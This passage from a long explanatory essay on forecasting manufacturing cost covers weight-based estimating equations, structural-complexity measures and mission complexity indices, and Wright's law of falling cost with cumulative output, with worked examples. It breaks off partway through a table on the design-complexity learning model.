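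When the shipbuilder Electric Boat moved from the Sturgeon class of submarine to the Los Angeles class in the late 1960s, its cost estimates were off, partly because the electronics became lighter and much more expensive. Grant found that by 2008 the company used weight to estimate the cost of little besides steel plate.

Applying older cost models to small satellites involved both extrapolation and transfer. Mahr and colleagues recount that the models overestimated the cost of satellites lighter than those in the data. The makers of these satellites also used commercial off-the-shelf hardware and software.

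The estimates were too high, which suggests that size was not the only problem. Applying a large product's cost per kilogram to a smaller one usually gives too low a figure. However, an equation with a large fixed cost can give too high a figure for products below its size range, so size may have contributed. For their own model, the Aerospace Corporation's analysts collected data on small satellites built after 1990, which matched both the smaller size and the newer ways of working.

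CubeSats, tiny satellites built from standard 10 cm cubes, then created the same difficulty for the Small Satellite Cost Model. They are well under the model's 1,000 kg limit, but a mass limit doesn't account for how a satellite is developed. Mahr and colleagues rule out using the model for CubeSats because CubeSat developers work in a completely different way from the teams whose satellites supplied the data.

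Foreman, Le Moigne and de Weck report in *A Survey of Cost Estimating Methodologies for Distributed Spacecraft Missions* that The Aerospace Corporation built another model for satellites well under 50 kg, especially those under 10 kg, but never released it to the public. They warn that applying a cost estimating relationship (CER) to an innovative mission may be inappropriate.

The same researchers ran into the problem when they built a tool to estimate the cost of satellite constellations. In *Satellite Constellation Cost Modeling*, Foreman, Le Moigne and de Weck (2016) compared an older cost model for uncrewed spacecraft with the Small Satellite Cost Model. The two models gave substantially different payload costs for spacecraft that carried an infrared sensor and differed only in total mass.

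Their tool used the older model for satellites of 1,000 kg or more and the small-satellite model for lighter ones, so adding or removing a kilogram at the boundary could make the estimated cost jump. The researchers used a NASA instrument cost model for the payload and planned to blend the other two models near 1,000 kg. Blending would remove the jump, but it wouldn't show which model was right for a 1,000 kg satellite, because that depends on how its makers intend to build it.

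### What better data can repair

Cost estimators can answer much of this by sorting the data into groups of similar products and adding other cost drivers to the equation. The US Navy's cost-estimating handbook, as Grant quotes it, calls weight the most common parameter but encourages estimators to look for others. Most of the Navy's equations for submarines do not use weight.

Some of the repairs are simple. In the Navy's method, which Lee sets out, an estimator can give each material its own cost per ton:

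cost = (steel cost per ton × tons of steel) + (new material's cost per ton × tons of new material)

Suppose a designer replaces 100 tons of steel structure at $10,000 a ton with 50 tons of composite at $40,000 a ton (both prices are invented). The structure weighs half as much, and the equation correctly doubles its cost, from $1 million to $2 million. But the estimator needs a cost per ton for the composite, which has to come from structures already built.

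Mass has also remained a good predictor of cost in some hardware families. Large, Campbell and Cates (1976), in *Parametric Equations for Estimating Aircraft Airframe Costs*, found that weight and speed explained differences in airframe cost better than any other objective measure. For fighters, Hess and Romanoff (1987), in *Aircraft Airframe Cost Estimating Relationships*, chose a set of equations based on airframe weight alone.

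A simple cost per ton can even be more accurate than the official estimate. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimates the cost of future ships from the cost per thousand tons of similar past ones. Lee describes its estimate for the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship that the Navy expected to buy for $260 million in 2009 dollars. The Office used an earlier class of frigate to estimate that the first ships would cost about $600 million each. The budgeted cost of the first one reached $670 million.

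The Office's later report on another frigate, *The Cost of the Navy's New Frigate* (2020), combined weight with other evidence. The Navy's estimate implied a lower cost per thousand tons than for any surface warship since 1970. The new ship would also be more densely built than the design it was based on, with somewhat more complex weapons. Both facts suggested that the ship would cost more than the Navy expected.

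Sorting products into groups improves a forecast only if the groups follow different trends. NASA's spacecraft differed so much by type of power and propulsion that separate averages were far better than a single one. But Large (1977), in *A Comparison of Cost Models for Fighter Aircraft*, got essentially the same estimates for fighters from a sample of fighters alone as from one that included other aircraft. Sorting always leaves fewer products in each group, and splitting Lee's 13 ships in half would leave only six or seven in each.

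Better statistical methods can't supply data on a technology that nobody has used yet. *Estimating Future Air Dominance* points out that data for estimating the cost of a new military aircraft are scarce and often seem out of date, because these aircraft take years to develop and few programmes reach completion.

Adding another cost driver can also improve an equation's fit without explaining the cost. In a passage quoted in *Augustine's Law* (Johnstone, 2022), the aerospace executive Norman Augustine argued that the unit cost of military aircraft tracked "the passage of time" more closely than it tracked weight, speed or manoeuvrability. Adding the year to the equation would probably improve its match to past aircraft costs. But the year stands in for everything designers added over time, so including it wouldn't show an engineer how to make an aircraft cheaper.

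Even with more data on past products, the slope won't measure how weight itself affects cost, because designers rarely changed weight alone. To find out what removing a tonne will cost, an estimator needs either designs that meet the same requirements at different weights, as the submarine decks did, or an estimate of the material and hours the change involves.

Grant adds that a cost driver can lose its value once officials start to manage by it. Suppose a shipbuilder knows that the Navy expects a certain cost per ton. The Navy will accept increases up to that figure fairly easily and question anything above it. Costs can then settle near the figure because everyone expects it, and the equation would appear to predict well even for a ship that its builder could have made for less.

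## How complexity raises cost

The Ticonderoga cruisers cost over 60% more per ton than the destroyers they were based on, and the usual explanation is complexity. A product can be complex because it has many parts, because its parts are hard to make, because they connect to one another in many places, or because its tolerances are tight, meaning that each dimension may differ only slightly from the drawing. To predict cost from complexity, a forecaster has to measure at least one of these properties.

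Even part count depends on the level of detail. *Structural Complexity Quantification for Engineered Complex Systems and Implications on System Architecture* (Sinha and de Weck, 2013) divides a geared turbofan, a recent type of jet engine, into 73 components. *When is complex too complex?* (de Weck, 2016) quotes a news report that gives a count of about 800 parts for Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan. Both counts are reasonable, but a forecaster can't compare one product's components with another's individual parts.

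### Where the extra cost comes from

Someone has to buy or make each part, store it, put it in place and fasten it. Suppose that fitting a part takes 12 seconds and labour costs $30 an hour. Each part then adds 10 cents to the cost of every pump, so a pump with 60 parts costs $6 to assemble and one with 20 costs $2. Each different part also needs a drawing, a mould or machine program, and a way to inspect it, but the firm pays for most of that only once. It therefore costs far more to prepare for 60 different castings than for 60 identical screws.

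A few difficult parts can matter more than all the others. In the report that de Weck quotes, about five of the 800 parts in the Pratt & Whitney engine were slowing production. The fan blades took about 60 days to make, twice as long as they should have. An average difficulty score for the engine would have hidden these few problem parts.

Connections between parts add joints to make and test, and they add design work because a change to one part can force changes to the parts it touches. De Weck's diagram of the Wright Flyer has only 18 parts, including the pilot, but 86 physical, mass, energy and information connections. A product can also fail at a connection even when every part is sound. According to Cheng and Smith in *Learning from Other People's Mistakes*, the Skipper satellite failed because someone had connected its solar panels backward.

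Tight tolerances raise cost because they lead to more rejected parts, slower machining and more measurement. Suppose a lathe turns shafts whose diameters follow a bell curve around the target, with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. About 0.3% of the shafts fall outside a tolerance of ±0.03 mm, 4.6% fall outside ±0.02 mm, and 32% fall outside ±0.01 mm. At ±0.01 mm, the maker has to scrap or rework about a third of the shafts, or buy a more precise lathe.

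Adding parts can require tighter tolerances on each one. If five parts sit end to end and their total length must be accurate to within 0.1 mm, the designer can guarantee this only by holding each part to within 0.02 mm.

### The chance that everything works

Suppose a product works only if all its parts work, each part has a 99.9% chance of working, and faults occur independently. The chance that a newly assembled product works is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of parts.

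| Parts | Products that work first time | Average faults per product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1 |

With 1,000 parts, almost two in three products fail their first test. To get the pass rate back to 90.5%, the maker would need parts that are 99.99% reliable, which means a tenth as many faults.

The cost of faulty products depends on whether the maker can repair them. If each part costs $1 to buy and fit, a product with 100 parts costs $100 before testing, and one with 1,000 parts costs $1,000. A maker who throws away every faulty product pays about $110 for each working 100-part product and about $2,720 for each working 1,000-part product, or about 25 times as much for ten times as many parts.

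If the maker can find and fix any fault for $20, the average costs are only $102 and $1,020, and cost stays proportional to part count. But faults are often harder to find in a bigger product. If finding and fixing one took ten times as long in the larger product, its repairs would average $200 per product instead of $20. Cost can therefore rise faster than part count even when every part is equally easy to make. This is why makers test parts and subassemblies before final assembly, when faults are easier to find.

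### A formula for structural complexity

Sinha and de Weck, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combine parts and connections into a single number, which they call structural complexity:

C = C₁ + C₂ × C₃

C₁ is the sum of the complexities of the parts, each scored from 0 to 5. The scores can come from expert judgement or from NASA's technology readiness levels, which rate how mature a technology is. When readiness levels are used, the least mature part scores 5 and the most mature scores 0.

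C₂ is the sum of the complexities of the connections. Sinha and de Weck suggest starting with values between 0 and 1. A connection scores higher if it joins more complex parts, or if it carries, say, fluid and control signals as well as a load.

C₃ depends on how the connections are arranged. To calculate it, the analyst draws up a table with a row and a column for each part, and enters 1 where two parts connect and 0 elsewhere. The analyst then uses linear algebra to calculate a set of numbers called the table's singular values, and adds them to get the "graph energy". C₃ is the graph energy divided by the number of parts. C₃ is low when every part connects to one hub and higher when the connections are spread around. In one of Sinha and de Weck's examples, two layouts have the same number of parts and connections but graph energies of 4.9 and 6.83.

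A simplified version of the garden pump has a motor, an impeller and a casing, with invented scores of 3, 1 and 1, so C₁ is 5. The motor connects to the impeller and the casing, and each connection scores 0.5. The formula counts a two-way connection once in each direction, so C₂ is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The singular values are 1.41, 1.41 and 0, so C₃ is 2.83 ÷ 3, or 0.94. The pump's structural complexity is 5 + 2 × 0.94 = 6.9.

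Now suppose the designer also makes the casing support the impeller. The pump has no new parts and weighs about the same, but all three parts now connect to one another. C₂ rises to 3 and C₃ to 1.33, so the total is 5 + 3 × 1.33 = 9.0, an increase of about 30%.

Sinha and de Weck compared a geared turbofan jet engine with an older design. The geared turbofan had 6% more components and 34% more connections, and its structural complexity was 40% higher. Engineers who had worked on the engines scored the components, but there was too little data to score the connections separately, so every connection got the same value. Sinha and de Weck also calculated how removing each component would affect total complexity. Removing a simple air cooler could have a larger effect than removing the high-pressure turbine rotor, because of the cooler's position in the network.

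The formula has no term for tolerances, so they can affect the result only through the scores. If those scores come from technology readiness, an intricate part that factories have made for decades counts as having no complexity. That makes some sense for predicting how hard a product will be to develop, but it is much less useful for predicting what the product will cost to make.

### The ball-and-stick experiment

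The best-known result on whether effort rises with structural complexity comes from *Structural Complexity* (Sinha, Omer and de Weck, 2013). The MIT researchers asked twelve volunteers, whom they describe as a nearly homogeneous group, to build molecules from a chemistry teaching kit, in which balls stand for atoms and sticks for bonds. Each person worked from a flat picture of the structure and had to build it correctly. The researchers presented ten structures of varying complexity in random order and recorded the total time for each, including time spent correcting mistakes.

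They then fitted a power law, time = a × C^b, where C is the structure's complexity, and found an exponent *b* of 1.69. Doubling the complexity therefore multiplied the building time by about 3.2. They called the result preliminary, and the exponent changed between versions of the experiment.

| Source | Participants | Structures | Exponent | Time when complexity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and de Weck | 8 | 5 | 1.51 | × 2.8 |
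| Sinha and colleagues | 12 | 10 | 1.69 | × 3.2 |
| de Weck | 17 | 12 | 1.48 | × 2.8 |

The largest version gives the lowest exponent, 1.48, which Sinha (2014) also reports in a doctoral thesis. A forecaster who wants one number from this work should probably use about 1.5, as de Weck does. In all three versions, time rises faster than complexity.

It is less clear that complexity, rather than size, caused the increase. The structures ranged from 3 to 46 atoms, and de Weck reports that complexity rose almost in proportion to the number of atoms (to the power of 1.08). A count of atoms would therefore have predicted building time nearly as well, with an exponent of about 1.6. Three structures had the same number of atoms and bonds in different arrangements, making them a better test of the formula, but their complexity ranged only from 3.4 to 4.0.

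The experiment measured how long people take to assemble an unfamiliar object from finished parts. Sinha and colleagues use that time as a stand-in for development effort, and offer the result as evidence that development cost rises faster than complexity. The result is not evidence about the unit cost of a factory product, because workers or machines in a factory repeat the same assembly thousands of times. The experiment also left out the work of making the parts to a tolerance and inspecting them.

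There is little direct evidence on development cost. Sinha and de Weck fitted the same kind of curve to a family of hair dryers and a group of satellites, and got exponents of 1.16 and 1.3. Each curve is based on three products, which they acknowledge is too few for statistical significance.

De Weck nevertheless applies an exponent of 1.5 to engines. In a later scoring, the new engine was 42% more complex than the old one. With that exponent, research and development cost would rise by 69%. The increase would be 50% with the hair dryers' exponent and 81% with an exponent of 1.69. All three figures are for non-recurring cost.

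### A complexity index for space missions

Spacecraft allow a more direct test, because analysts have records of what many missions cost. In May 2000 David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, the research organisation that developed the Small Satellite Cost Model, presented a complexity index for more than 40 American missions launched in the 1990s. NASA was then trying to build missions "faster, better, cheaper", and Bearden wanted to know when a mission was too fast and too cheap.

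To score a mission, analysts rank it against the others in the database on one property at a time, express each rank as a percentage, and average the results. Bearden used 21 properties. Bitten (2008), in *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends*, shows a later version with about 40. In Bitten's example, a satellite scores 73% for its launch mass of 973 kg and 43% for its three instruments. Design choices have set scores, such as 0% for its aluminium structure and 100% for its lithium-ion battery. The satellite's scores average 60%, which the analysts then rescale to 79%.

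The index tracked development cost closely. Bitten gives this curve, in millions of 2005 dollars:

cost = 5.69 × e^(5.99 × index)

The model predicts a cost of $62 million for a mission with a complexity index of 40% and $114 million for one at 50%. Each extra ten percentage points raises cost by about 82% and development time by about 19%. The index explained 90% of the variation in cost and 72% of the variation in development time.

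Complex missions also failed more often. Among the NASA missions reviewed in 2000, those that failed or were impaired had an average complexity of 93%, compared with 58% for successful ones. Bearden attributed this to many of the failed or impaired missions having too little money or time for their complexity.

Missions can also become more complex during development. Freaner, Bitten and colleagues (2008), in *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs*, followed ten NASA missions from preliminary design to launch. Their average complexity index rose from about 51% to 57%, while their mass grew by 43% and their cost by 76%. On the Aerospace Corporation's curve, a six-point rise would increase cost by only about 40%. Much of the remaining growth probably occurred because the initial budgets were too small even for the original designs, since most of them were well below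 the curve.

### Goddard's reanalysis

Analysts at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried to reproduce Bearden's study in July 2000. Goddard had an interest in the result because it had built several "faster, better, cheaper" missions and Bearden's conclusions didn't match its experience. Smart, Fryer and Born describe the findings in *Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*.

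This version of the index used 14 properties instead of 21, because near duplicates, such as a satellite's power at the start and end of its life, can give one subsystem too much weight. It also lacked data on two of the missions. These small changes in data and assumptions reduced the share of variation in cost that the index explained from 80% in Bearden's study to 66%, and the share of variation in development time from 46% to 7%.

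Their most damaging finding was that a satellite's launch mass alone explained 82% of the variation in Bearden's complexity index. The index may therefore be, at least in part, a proxy for mass. Bitten's later version still includes four separate masses.

Smart and colleagues also questioned the choice of missions. About half were not NASA's, and these tended to be smaller, simpler and cheaper. Removing them cut the share of cost variation explained by complexity from 78% to 51%. The analysts illustrated the problem with eight invented missions, four cheap and simple and four expensive and complex. Within each group cost had no relation to complexity, but across all eight the correlation was 95%.

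The later versions of the index draw on more than 150 satellites, so the sample is no longer small, but other objections remain. The satellites in Bitten's table range from 12 kg to over 18 tonnes, and almost any measure of size would explain much of the cost variation across such a range. A better test would be whether the index improves a forecast that already includes mass.

The Goddard team fitted a model to more than 50 NASA missions and found little connection between complexity and failure. The maturity of a mission's technology was a better predictor. But only six of the missions had failed, and the model had six predictors, so this result is fragile too.

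The index also needs recalibration for new kinds of spacecraft. Swartwout (2022), in *Smallsat Mission Assurance*, describes a version adapted for 28 NASA CubeSats, with scores from 0 (PhoneSat) to 100 (MarCO). The weights still needed work before the scores matched cost and schedule.

### Manufacturing-complexity factors

Commercial estimating software usually keeps mass and adjusts for complexity with a factor, which takes the place of the constant *a* in the power law for mass:

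cost = manufacturing-complexity factor × mass^b

The commercial equations have more inputs, but the factor has the same role in them. Suppose a 5 kg structural panel costs $20,000 and a 5 kg star tracker, a camera that works out which way a satellite is pointing, costs $600,000. The two have the same mass, so the tracker's factor is 30 times the panel's. If *b* is 0.7, a new 4 kg tracker should cost about $513,000.

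Analysts calibrate these factors by working backwards from the known cost and mass of finished components. *Model-based Cost Engineering Space Missions Estimating* (Price, Hayes and Jacobs, 2022) explains where the values in TruePlanning, a commercial package, come from. The developers combined about 12,000 records of hardware and software products, US Air Force data on spacecraft components, and older values, some from 1975. They then averaged the factor for each type of component. The package has 119 newer types of space equipment, from hinges to solar arrays.

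In a separate version for space missions, users also choose the quality class of the parts. The classes range from the highest-quality parts down to those bought from shops such as Home Depot.

The factor is based on past costs, not a count of parts or connections, so it reflects anything that made the component expensive, including small batches and heavy testing. If a factory began making equally intricate star trackers by the thousand, the old factor would probably overestimate their cost. The factor is best understood as a cost per kilogram for a narrow family of components, adjusted for size. It works well when the new component belongs to that family and will be made in similar numbers.

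### Intricate and cheap

A product with many parts can still be cheap. A typical bicycle chain has 116 links and about 460 plates, pins and rollers, yet a basic one sells for roughly $15, or about 3 cents a part. If each part had a 0.1% chance of being faulty, 37% of chains would have at least one faulty part. Chain makers must keep the fault rate far lower than that, and at this price they can't pay a person to inspect every pin.

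The chain has only about four different parts, each repeated many times. The maker designs those parts, sets up machines to make them, and learns how to keep the machines accurate. It spreads the cost of that work over millions of chains.

Tight tolerances can be cheap in the same way. A standard skateboard wheel bearing has a bore accurate to within about 0.008 mm, and costs around a dollar or less in bulk. It weighs about 12 grams, so at a dollar each it costs about $80 per kilogram, or 60 times as much as mill steel. Mass production has made the bearing cheap, but the grinding, hardening and inspection still cost many times more than the metal.

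A complex product isn't necessarily expensive, but it usually costs more than a simpler one made in the same numbers. The garden pump shows how the gap changes with volume. The original costs $400,000 for design, tooling and testing, then $60 a unit to make. Suppose a more complex version, with more parts and tighter tolerances, costs $800,000 up front and $75 a unit.

| Pumps made | Extra non-recurring cost per pump | Extra unit cost | Total extra cost per pump |
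|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,000 | $15 | $4,015 |
| 10,000 | $40 | $15 | $55 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.40 | $15 | $15.40 |

Higher production volume can spread the cost of designing the parts, making the moulds, qualifying the product and working out why early units fail over more units. The evidence from the ball-and-stick experiment and the mission index is mostly about these costs. A more complex product still needs extra material, machine time, assembly steps and tests for every unit, and some repairs remain even when the process is running well. These costs last as long as the design and the production method stay the same.

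High volume can justify changing the manufacturing method. If $10 of the complex pump's extra $15 is assembly labour, a $300,000 machine that cuts this to $2 pays for itself after 37,500 pumps. The machine is a non-recurring cost that replaces $8 of recurring cost per pump. A firm that expects to sell only 1,000 pumps wouldn't buy it, and would pay the full extra $15 on each pump. A design's complexity may also affect how quickly its cost falls with experience.

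Many makers of complex hardware never produce even 1,000 units. Swartwout counted 414 organisations that had launched CubeSats by June 2022. Of these, 243 had built only one, so they could not spread its design cost over more units.

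## Why cost falls as production accumulates

Products usually become cheaper to build as their makers produce more of them. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, described this pattern in a 1936 paper, "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". He had been studying how cost changed with quantity since 1922, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). Labour per aeroplane fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number built, and material and overhead costs fell too.

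Wright had only two small data series, one covering fewer than 150 aeroplanes and the other fewer than 40, as Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*. Later researchers found that the same formula fitted shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. According to Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, the Boston Consulting Group applied the formula to the whole cost of a product in 1966 and named the result the "experience curve" to distinguish it from the older learning curve for labour hours.

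### The arithmetic of Wright's law

The formula is a power law, like the one for mass:

cost = a × (cumulative units)^(−b)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how fast cost falls. Doubling the number of units multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether the maker goes from 10 units to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The learning rate is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). For a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8, so *b* is about 0.322.

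Suppose the first unit of a product costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%.

| Doublings | Units made | Cost of the newest unit | Share of starting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | $800 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | $640 | 64% |
| 3 | 8 | $512 | 51.2% |
| 5 | 32 | $328 | 32.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | $107 | 10.7% |

The cost nearly halves by the eighth unit, after three doublings, but the tenth doubling alone takes another 512 units. Differences in the learning rate also compound. After ten doublings, a 10% learning rate leaves 35% of the starting cost, while a 30% rate leaves less than 3%.

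Each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last unless annual output grows. A factory that makes 1,000 units every year doubles its cumulative output in its second year, then needs two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that.

Wright applied the formula to the average cost of all the aeroplanes built so far. J. R. Crawford, who studied aircraft production in the Second World War, applied it to the cost of the newest one. Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) report in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?* that American defence analysts mostly use Crawford's version. If the average cost of *x* units is a × x^(−b), their total cost is a × x^(1−b), and once *x* is large, one more unit costs (1 − b) times the average. At a 20% learning rate, that unit costs 68% of the average, so a forecaster who mistakes Wright's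 average for the unit cost will overestimate the unit cost by almost half.

### What one curve lumps together

Wright gave several reasons for the fall in cost. Workers became more skilled, design changes interrupted them less often, each machine set-up served more aeroplanes, and better tools allowed less skilled people to do the work. Thompson (2012) argues in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that only one of these explanations is clearly about learning, and that the others also fit economies of scale. Mishina similarly notes that Wright's list nearly matches Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, which Smith used to explain the benefits of large-scale production.

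Even learning involves more than individual workers' practice. The economists Levitt, List and Syverson studied a car assembly plant where average defect rates fell by about 19% with each doubling of cumulative production, or by half with each tenfold increase. When the plant added a second shift, the new shift's defect rate started lower than the first shift's had, according to NBER's *Learning by Doing*. Worker absences had only a small effect on defects. Much of what the plant had learned was evidently built into its equipment and procedures.

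Automation can reduce how much is left to learn. In a 1952 study that Colasuonno describes, W. Z. Hirsch found average learning rates of about 13% for machining and 25% for assembly. Workers can find quicker ways to fit parts together, but a machine's speed limits how quickly it can cut metal. According to a Boeing study, thorough planning and tooling also leave less to improve later, because they make the first unit cheaper. A high learning rate can therefore indicate a badly prepared factory, so a steep curve is not a good reason to choose a production plan.

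Scale depends on how many units a factory makes in a year, rather than how many it has ever made. A larger order may earn a discount on materials, and a busy factory spreads its rent over more units. These savings disappear if output drops. Ahern and colleagues tested whether adding the production rate to the curve improved its fit for 68 US Air Force aircraft programmes:

cost = a × (cumulative units)^(−b) × (production rate)^(−c)

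The extra term cut each programme's median percentage error by 10% on average (confidence interval 1% to 19%). But Ahern and colleagues measured the errors on the same production lots they used to fit the equations, and adding a variable nearly always improves the fit to those lots. Each programme also had only about eight lots, so the improvement in a real forecast could be much smaller.

Research and cheaper inputs can lower cost independently of a factory's own experience. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, warn that a learning curve based only on cumulative output attributes savings from research to production. They suggest adding research spending as a second variable, although the data are often missing. They also attribute much of the improvement in solar panels to advances in semiconductor electronics, an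 industry with its own experience and research budgets.

The price of solar panels fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt between 1976 and 2019, or about 20% for each doubling of installed capacity, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. It lists several causes that together produced this smooth decline, including larger factories, more efficient panels, cheaper raw materials, cheaper finance and competition that kept profits low.

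The effect of the mix of causes is easiest to see when output falls. Boeing's main plant in Seattle needed 142,837 hours of direct labour for each of the five B-17 bombers it delivered in September 1941, and 15,316 hours for each one in August 1944. Mishina calculates a learning rate of about 28% from the simple curve. But monthly deliveries also rose from five to a peak of 362 over that period, so much of the saving could have come from scale. Boeing then began converting the plant to a newer bomber and cut B-17 output. By December 1944 each B-17 took 21,357 hours, 39% more than in August, even though cumulative output was still growing.

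Wright's law can't explain an increase like that, but lost economies of scale, disruption from the changeover, or forgetting could. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that unit cost did not fall steadily with cumulative output, and that a model in which experience fades over time fitted the data better. Only some of the experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next.

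The B-17 also shows that total cost can fall much less than labour hours. The government's price fell by 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824, while labour hours fell by almost 90% at their lowest. Materials made up most of the aircraft's cost, and Boeing had improved the aircraft in the meantime.

### Cheaper goods also sell more

Cost and cumulative output can follow Wright's law perfectly even if experience has no effect on cost. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, imagines that the cost of solar panels falls by 20% every two years for some reason unrelated to production. If cumulative output also happens to double every two years, a graph of cost against cumulative output will show a learning rate of 20%.

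The coincidence is more likely because customers buy more when prices fall. Suppose outside research cuts a product's cost by 10% a year, demand would grow by 10% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds about 1% to sales. Sales then grow by about 22% a year, and cumulative output eventually doubles roughly every three and a half years. Cost falls by about 30% with each doubling, so an analyst would find a learning rate of 30% even though all the savings came from outside research.

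Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a formula based on work by the economist William Nordhaus to show how the effects mix:

fitted exponent = (t + b × g) ÷ (g + e × t)

In this formula, *b* is the true effect of experience, *t* is the yearly rate at which cost would fall without added experience, *g* is the yearly growth in demand at a constant price, and *e* is how strongly sales respond to price. The fitted exponent equals *b* if *t* is zero. Otherwise it also depends on *t* and on the two market terms, *g* and *e*.

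Adding a time trend to the equation often fails to separate the effect of cumulative output from the effect of time. When output grows at a steady percentage rate, the logarithm of cumulative output rises almost linearly with time, so the data contain almost no information about which of the two lowers cost.

A forecaster may not need to know whether production causes costs to fall, provided hindcasts show that the curve predicts well and sales keep growing for the same reasons as before. The cause matters more to a government that subsidises a product to make it cheaper. In the 30% example, doubling output through subsidies would not lower the cost.

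### American war production as a natural experiment

Lafond and colleagues chose to study the Second World War because they wanted a period when demand did not depend on price. When the US Army ordered more tanks, it was not because tanks had become cheaper. The government's criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but by March 1942 there were only three criteria, starting with speed of delivery, and price was not among them. Orders also rose, levelled off and fell with the needs of the war, so experience and time did not move together as closely as they usually do.

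The researchers assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, including unpublished records from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from tables that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department.

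Factories had made many of these products before the war, so the researchers also had to estimate earlier experience. American firms built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it. The researchers therefore credited every aircraft model with earlier experience equal to 20% of its wartime output, or 136 aircraft for a model with a wartime output of 680.

For the monthly data, the researchers compared each month's change in cost with the change in cumulative output, their measure of experience. If cost falls faster in months when experience grows faster, the difference measures the effect of experience. The time trend is the fall in cost that would occur even if experience did not grow. The 523 products had only two cost figures each, so for these the researchers relied on differences between products instead.

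The learning rates below are conversions of their fitted exponents.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Experience accounts for roughly half of the decline overall, and *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion. Our World in Data cites the study as showing that experience drove prices down, but the study attributes only about half of the decline to experience.

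Some of these results are stronger than others. In the contract data, neither experience nor time was statistically significant when the equation included both, and the effect of experience disappeared when each branch had its own time trend. The labour data gave similar results under most methods, but they measure hours, and new machinery could have cut hours without cutting total cost by as much. The data on 523 products are the best guide to unit cost across many kinds of hardware, and the share attributed to experience is smallest there. Different assumptions about pre-war experience could reduce that share to about 30%.

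The researchers couldn't determine what "experience" consisted of. Research spending also grew quickly during the war, and they couldn't separate its effect without monthly figures for each product.

They found almost no effect from monthly output once they had accounted for experience and time. For example, the hours needed to build Ford's M-20 armoured car kept falling after production dropped sharply from its peak of 400 a month. The opposite happened with the B-17. Products varied a lot in this respect, which the averages don't show.

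### Experience and batteries

Most modern products have had no comparable shock to demand, so economists have to model the market instead. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) does this for electric-car batteries, using data from 13 countries that account for 95% of global electric-car sales. The model covers how buyers respond to prices and how car makers and battery suppliers set them, so the researchers can infer battery costs that the suppliers don't publish.

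They estimate a learning rate of 9.2%, after adjusting for industry-wide technological progress, economies of scale, input costs and car makers' experience in assembling electric cars. (Another version of the paper gives 7.5%.) Without those adjustments, the curve is about twice as steep. Battery prices have fallen by 19% for each doubling of cumulative production since 1998, according to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades*. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it is consistent with the wartime data.

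After ten doublings of cumulative production, cost falls to 12% of its starting level at a rate of 19% per doubling, and to 38% at a rate of 9.2%. The higher rate is better for predicting prices if research, factory size and input costs continue to change as they have. The lower rate is closer to what a maker should expect from building more batteries while everything else stays the same.

Falling costs also increase production. EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, reports that in a model, subsidies alone raise global electric-car sales by 29.9%. With learning included, sales rise by 170%, because the extra sales make batteries cheaper, which attracts more buyers.

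### A model of trial and error

None of this explains why cost should follow a power law, or why some products have steeper curves than others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation based on the connections between a product's parts.

In their model, a product consists of components that each have a cost. Changing one component also changes the cost of others that depend on it. A new motor for the garden pump, for instance, might need a different casing. The component and its dependants form a cluster of *d* components. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

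1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components that the change would affect.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if the cluster's total falls, and otherwise keep the old design.

If a part affects nothing else, *d* is 1. Suppose each trial produces a new version of the part, whose cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1. If the part now costs 10 cents, one trial in ten will produce a cheaper version. At 5 cents, one in twenty will. A successful trial cuts the cost by half on average, so each halving takes about twice as many trials as the one before. Starting from $1, the average cost after *t* trials is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*) dollars, which is 10 cents after nine trials and 1 cent after 99. When the number of trials is large, doubling it cuts the average cost by about 50%.

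When three parts are connected, changing one changes the cost of all three. If each costs 10 cents, a trial succeeds only if three random costs total less than 30 cents. The chance of that is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about one in 222. If each costs 5 cents, the chance is about one in 1,778, one-eighth as large. Each halving of cost therefore takes about eight times as many trials as the one before. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so cost falls by about 21% each time the number of trials doubles, close to Wright's figure for aeroplanes.

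In general, the exponent in Wright's law is

b = 1 ÷ (γ × d)

where γ describes how rare cheap versions of a component are. It equals 1 when all costs are equally likely, as in both examples, and is higher when low costs are harder to find.

| Components in each cluster (d) | Exponent when γ = 1 | Learning rate |
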